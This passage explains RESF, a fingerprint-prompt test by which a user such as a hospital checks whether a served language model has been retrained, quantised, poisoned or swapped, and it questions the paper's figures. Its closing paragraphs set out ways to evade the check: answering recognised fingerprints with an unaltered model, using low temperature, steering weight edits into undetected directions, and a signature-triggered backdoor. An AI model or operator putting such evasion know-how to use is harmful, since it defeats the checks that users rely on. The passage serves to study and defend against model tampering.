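If the hospital has no auditor with the weights, it can still send the model test questions. Ordinary questions seldom expose a slight change to the model, so *RESF*, a 2025 EMNLP paper by Hu, Bai and colleagues, uses specially constructed prompts called fingerprints. The model's owner has to create them, because this requires the weights. A trusted third party can then store them and pass them to users.

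A good fingerprint x produces almost the same first token every time from the original model, but a different one after a small change. Hu and colleagues look for prompts that maximise

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x).

H(x) is the *entropy* of the first token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. S(x) measures how much this entropy changes when the weights change slightly, and λ sets the balance between the two. The resulting prompts look like gibberish. Creating 100 of them for a model with 7 billion parameters took about eight hours on two GPUs.

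The test then decides between two hypotheses about the weights θ:

H₀: θ = θ₀ (unchanged) and H₁: θ = θ₀ + Δ (changed by some Δ ≠ 0).

The user sends the same fingerprint up to 100 times and records the first token of each answer. Two rules can raise an alarm, one of which covers tokens outside the recorded list. If these tokens together have a probability of 0.1 per cent, seeing one of them among the first 11 answers counts as tampering, since an unchanged model would produce one that early only about 1 per cent of the time.

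The other rule compares frequencies, starting after 30 answers. It has to allow for the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random without changing the weights. If the recorded probabilities are pᵢ, a different temperature turns them into

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / (p₁^β + p₂^β + … + p_K^β)

for some number β. Suppose the original model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time, "sure" 30 per cent and "no" 10 per cent. With β = 2, these become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the order stays the same. If 100 answers contain 30 "yes", 60 "sure" and 10 "no", no permitted temperature fits well. The usual measure of the mismatch, χ², adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

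χ² = (30 − 60)²/60 + (60 − 30)²/30 + (10 − 10)²/10 = 45.

The limit in this case is about 14.5, so the test raises an alarm. The limit is strict because the test rechecks the counts after every answer, up to 71 times, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Change to the model | Detected with one fingerprint | Detected with five fingerprints |
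|---|---|---|
| Retraining all the weights | 75 to 89% | Practically 100% |
| Retraining only the last three layers | 50 to 74% | Practically 100% |
| Training a small adapter | 32 to 64% | 96% to practically 100% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 38 to 82% | 97% to practically 100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 62 to 86% | Practically 100% |
| Replacement with another model | 64 to 93% | Practically 100% |

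The test wrongly flagged an unchanged model in 0.24 to 1.52 per cent of cases with one fingerprint, and in 0.01 to 0.54 per cent with five. The results with five are surprisingly good. If five independent fingerprints each detect an adapter 32 per cent of the time, at least one should detect it about 85 per cent of the time, but the reported figure for that model is 98 per cent. Counting any single alarm as a detection should also raise the false alarm rate, yet it fell. Evaluating all 500 answers together might improve both rates, so a hospital should find out how to combine the fingerprints before relying on these numbers.

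The server's operator may recognise the fingerprints and could then have an unaltered model answer them. The fingerprints scored about 5,700 on a common measure of how unusual a text is, compared with 22 for ordinary instructions. Hiding pieces of a fingerprint in normal text reduced the score to 32, which makes it much harder to recognise. A very low temperature also helps a dishonest operator, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time. At a temperature of 0.1, the lowest detection rate with five fingerprints was about 85 per cent.

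The tested changes were broad. Even the poisoned models had gone through general retraining, in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. With five fingerprints, the method detected such retraining 98.8 per cent of the time after only ten steps, but it may be much less sensitive to an edit that affects only what the model writes about one drug.

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee that a sufficiently large change to the weights lowers the probability of the expected token, but it covers only the direction that lowers it most. For a small change Δ, the probability shifts by roughly G · Δ, where G lists how strongly it depends on each weight. Take a model with two weights and G = (3, 4). The change Δ = (−0.03, −0.04) lowers the probability by about 0.25, but the equally large change Δ = (0.04, −0.03) shifts it by about 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. With billions of weights and a hundred fingerprints,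 changes in most directions barely shift the probabilities. An attacker who obtained the fingerprints could deliberately choose such a direction, and a narrow edit might happen to lie in one.

Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily reveal the tampering. The backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature leaves every other answer unchanged, so the hospital could send a million fingerprint questions and still get the same answers the original model would give.
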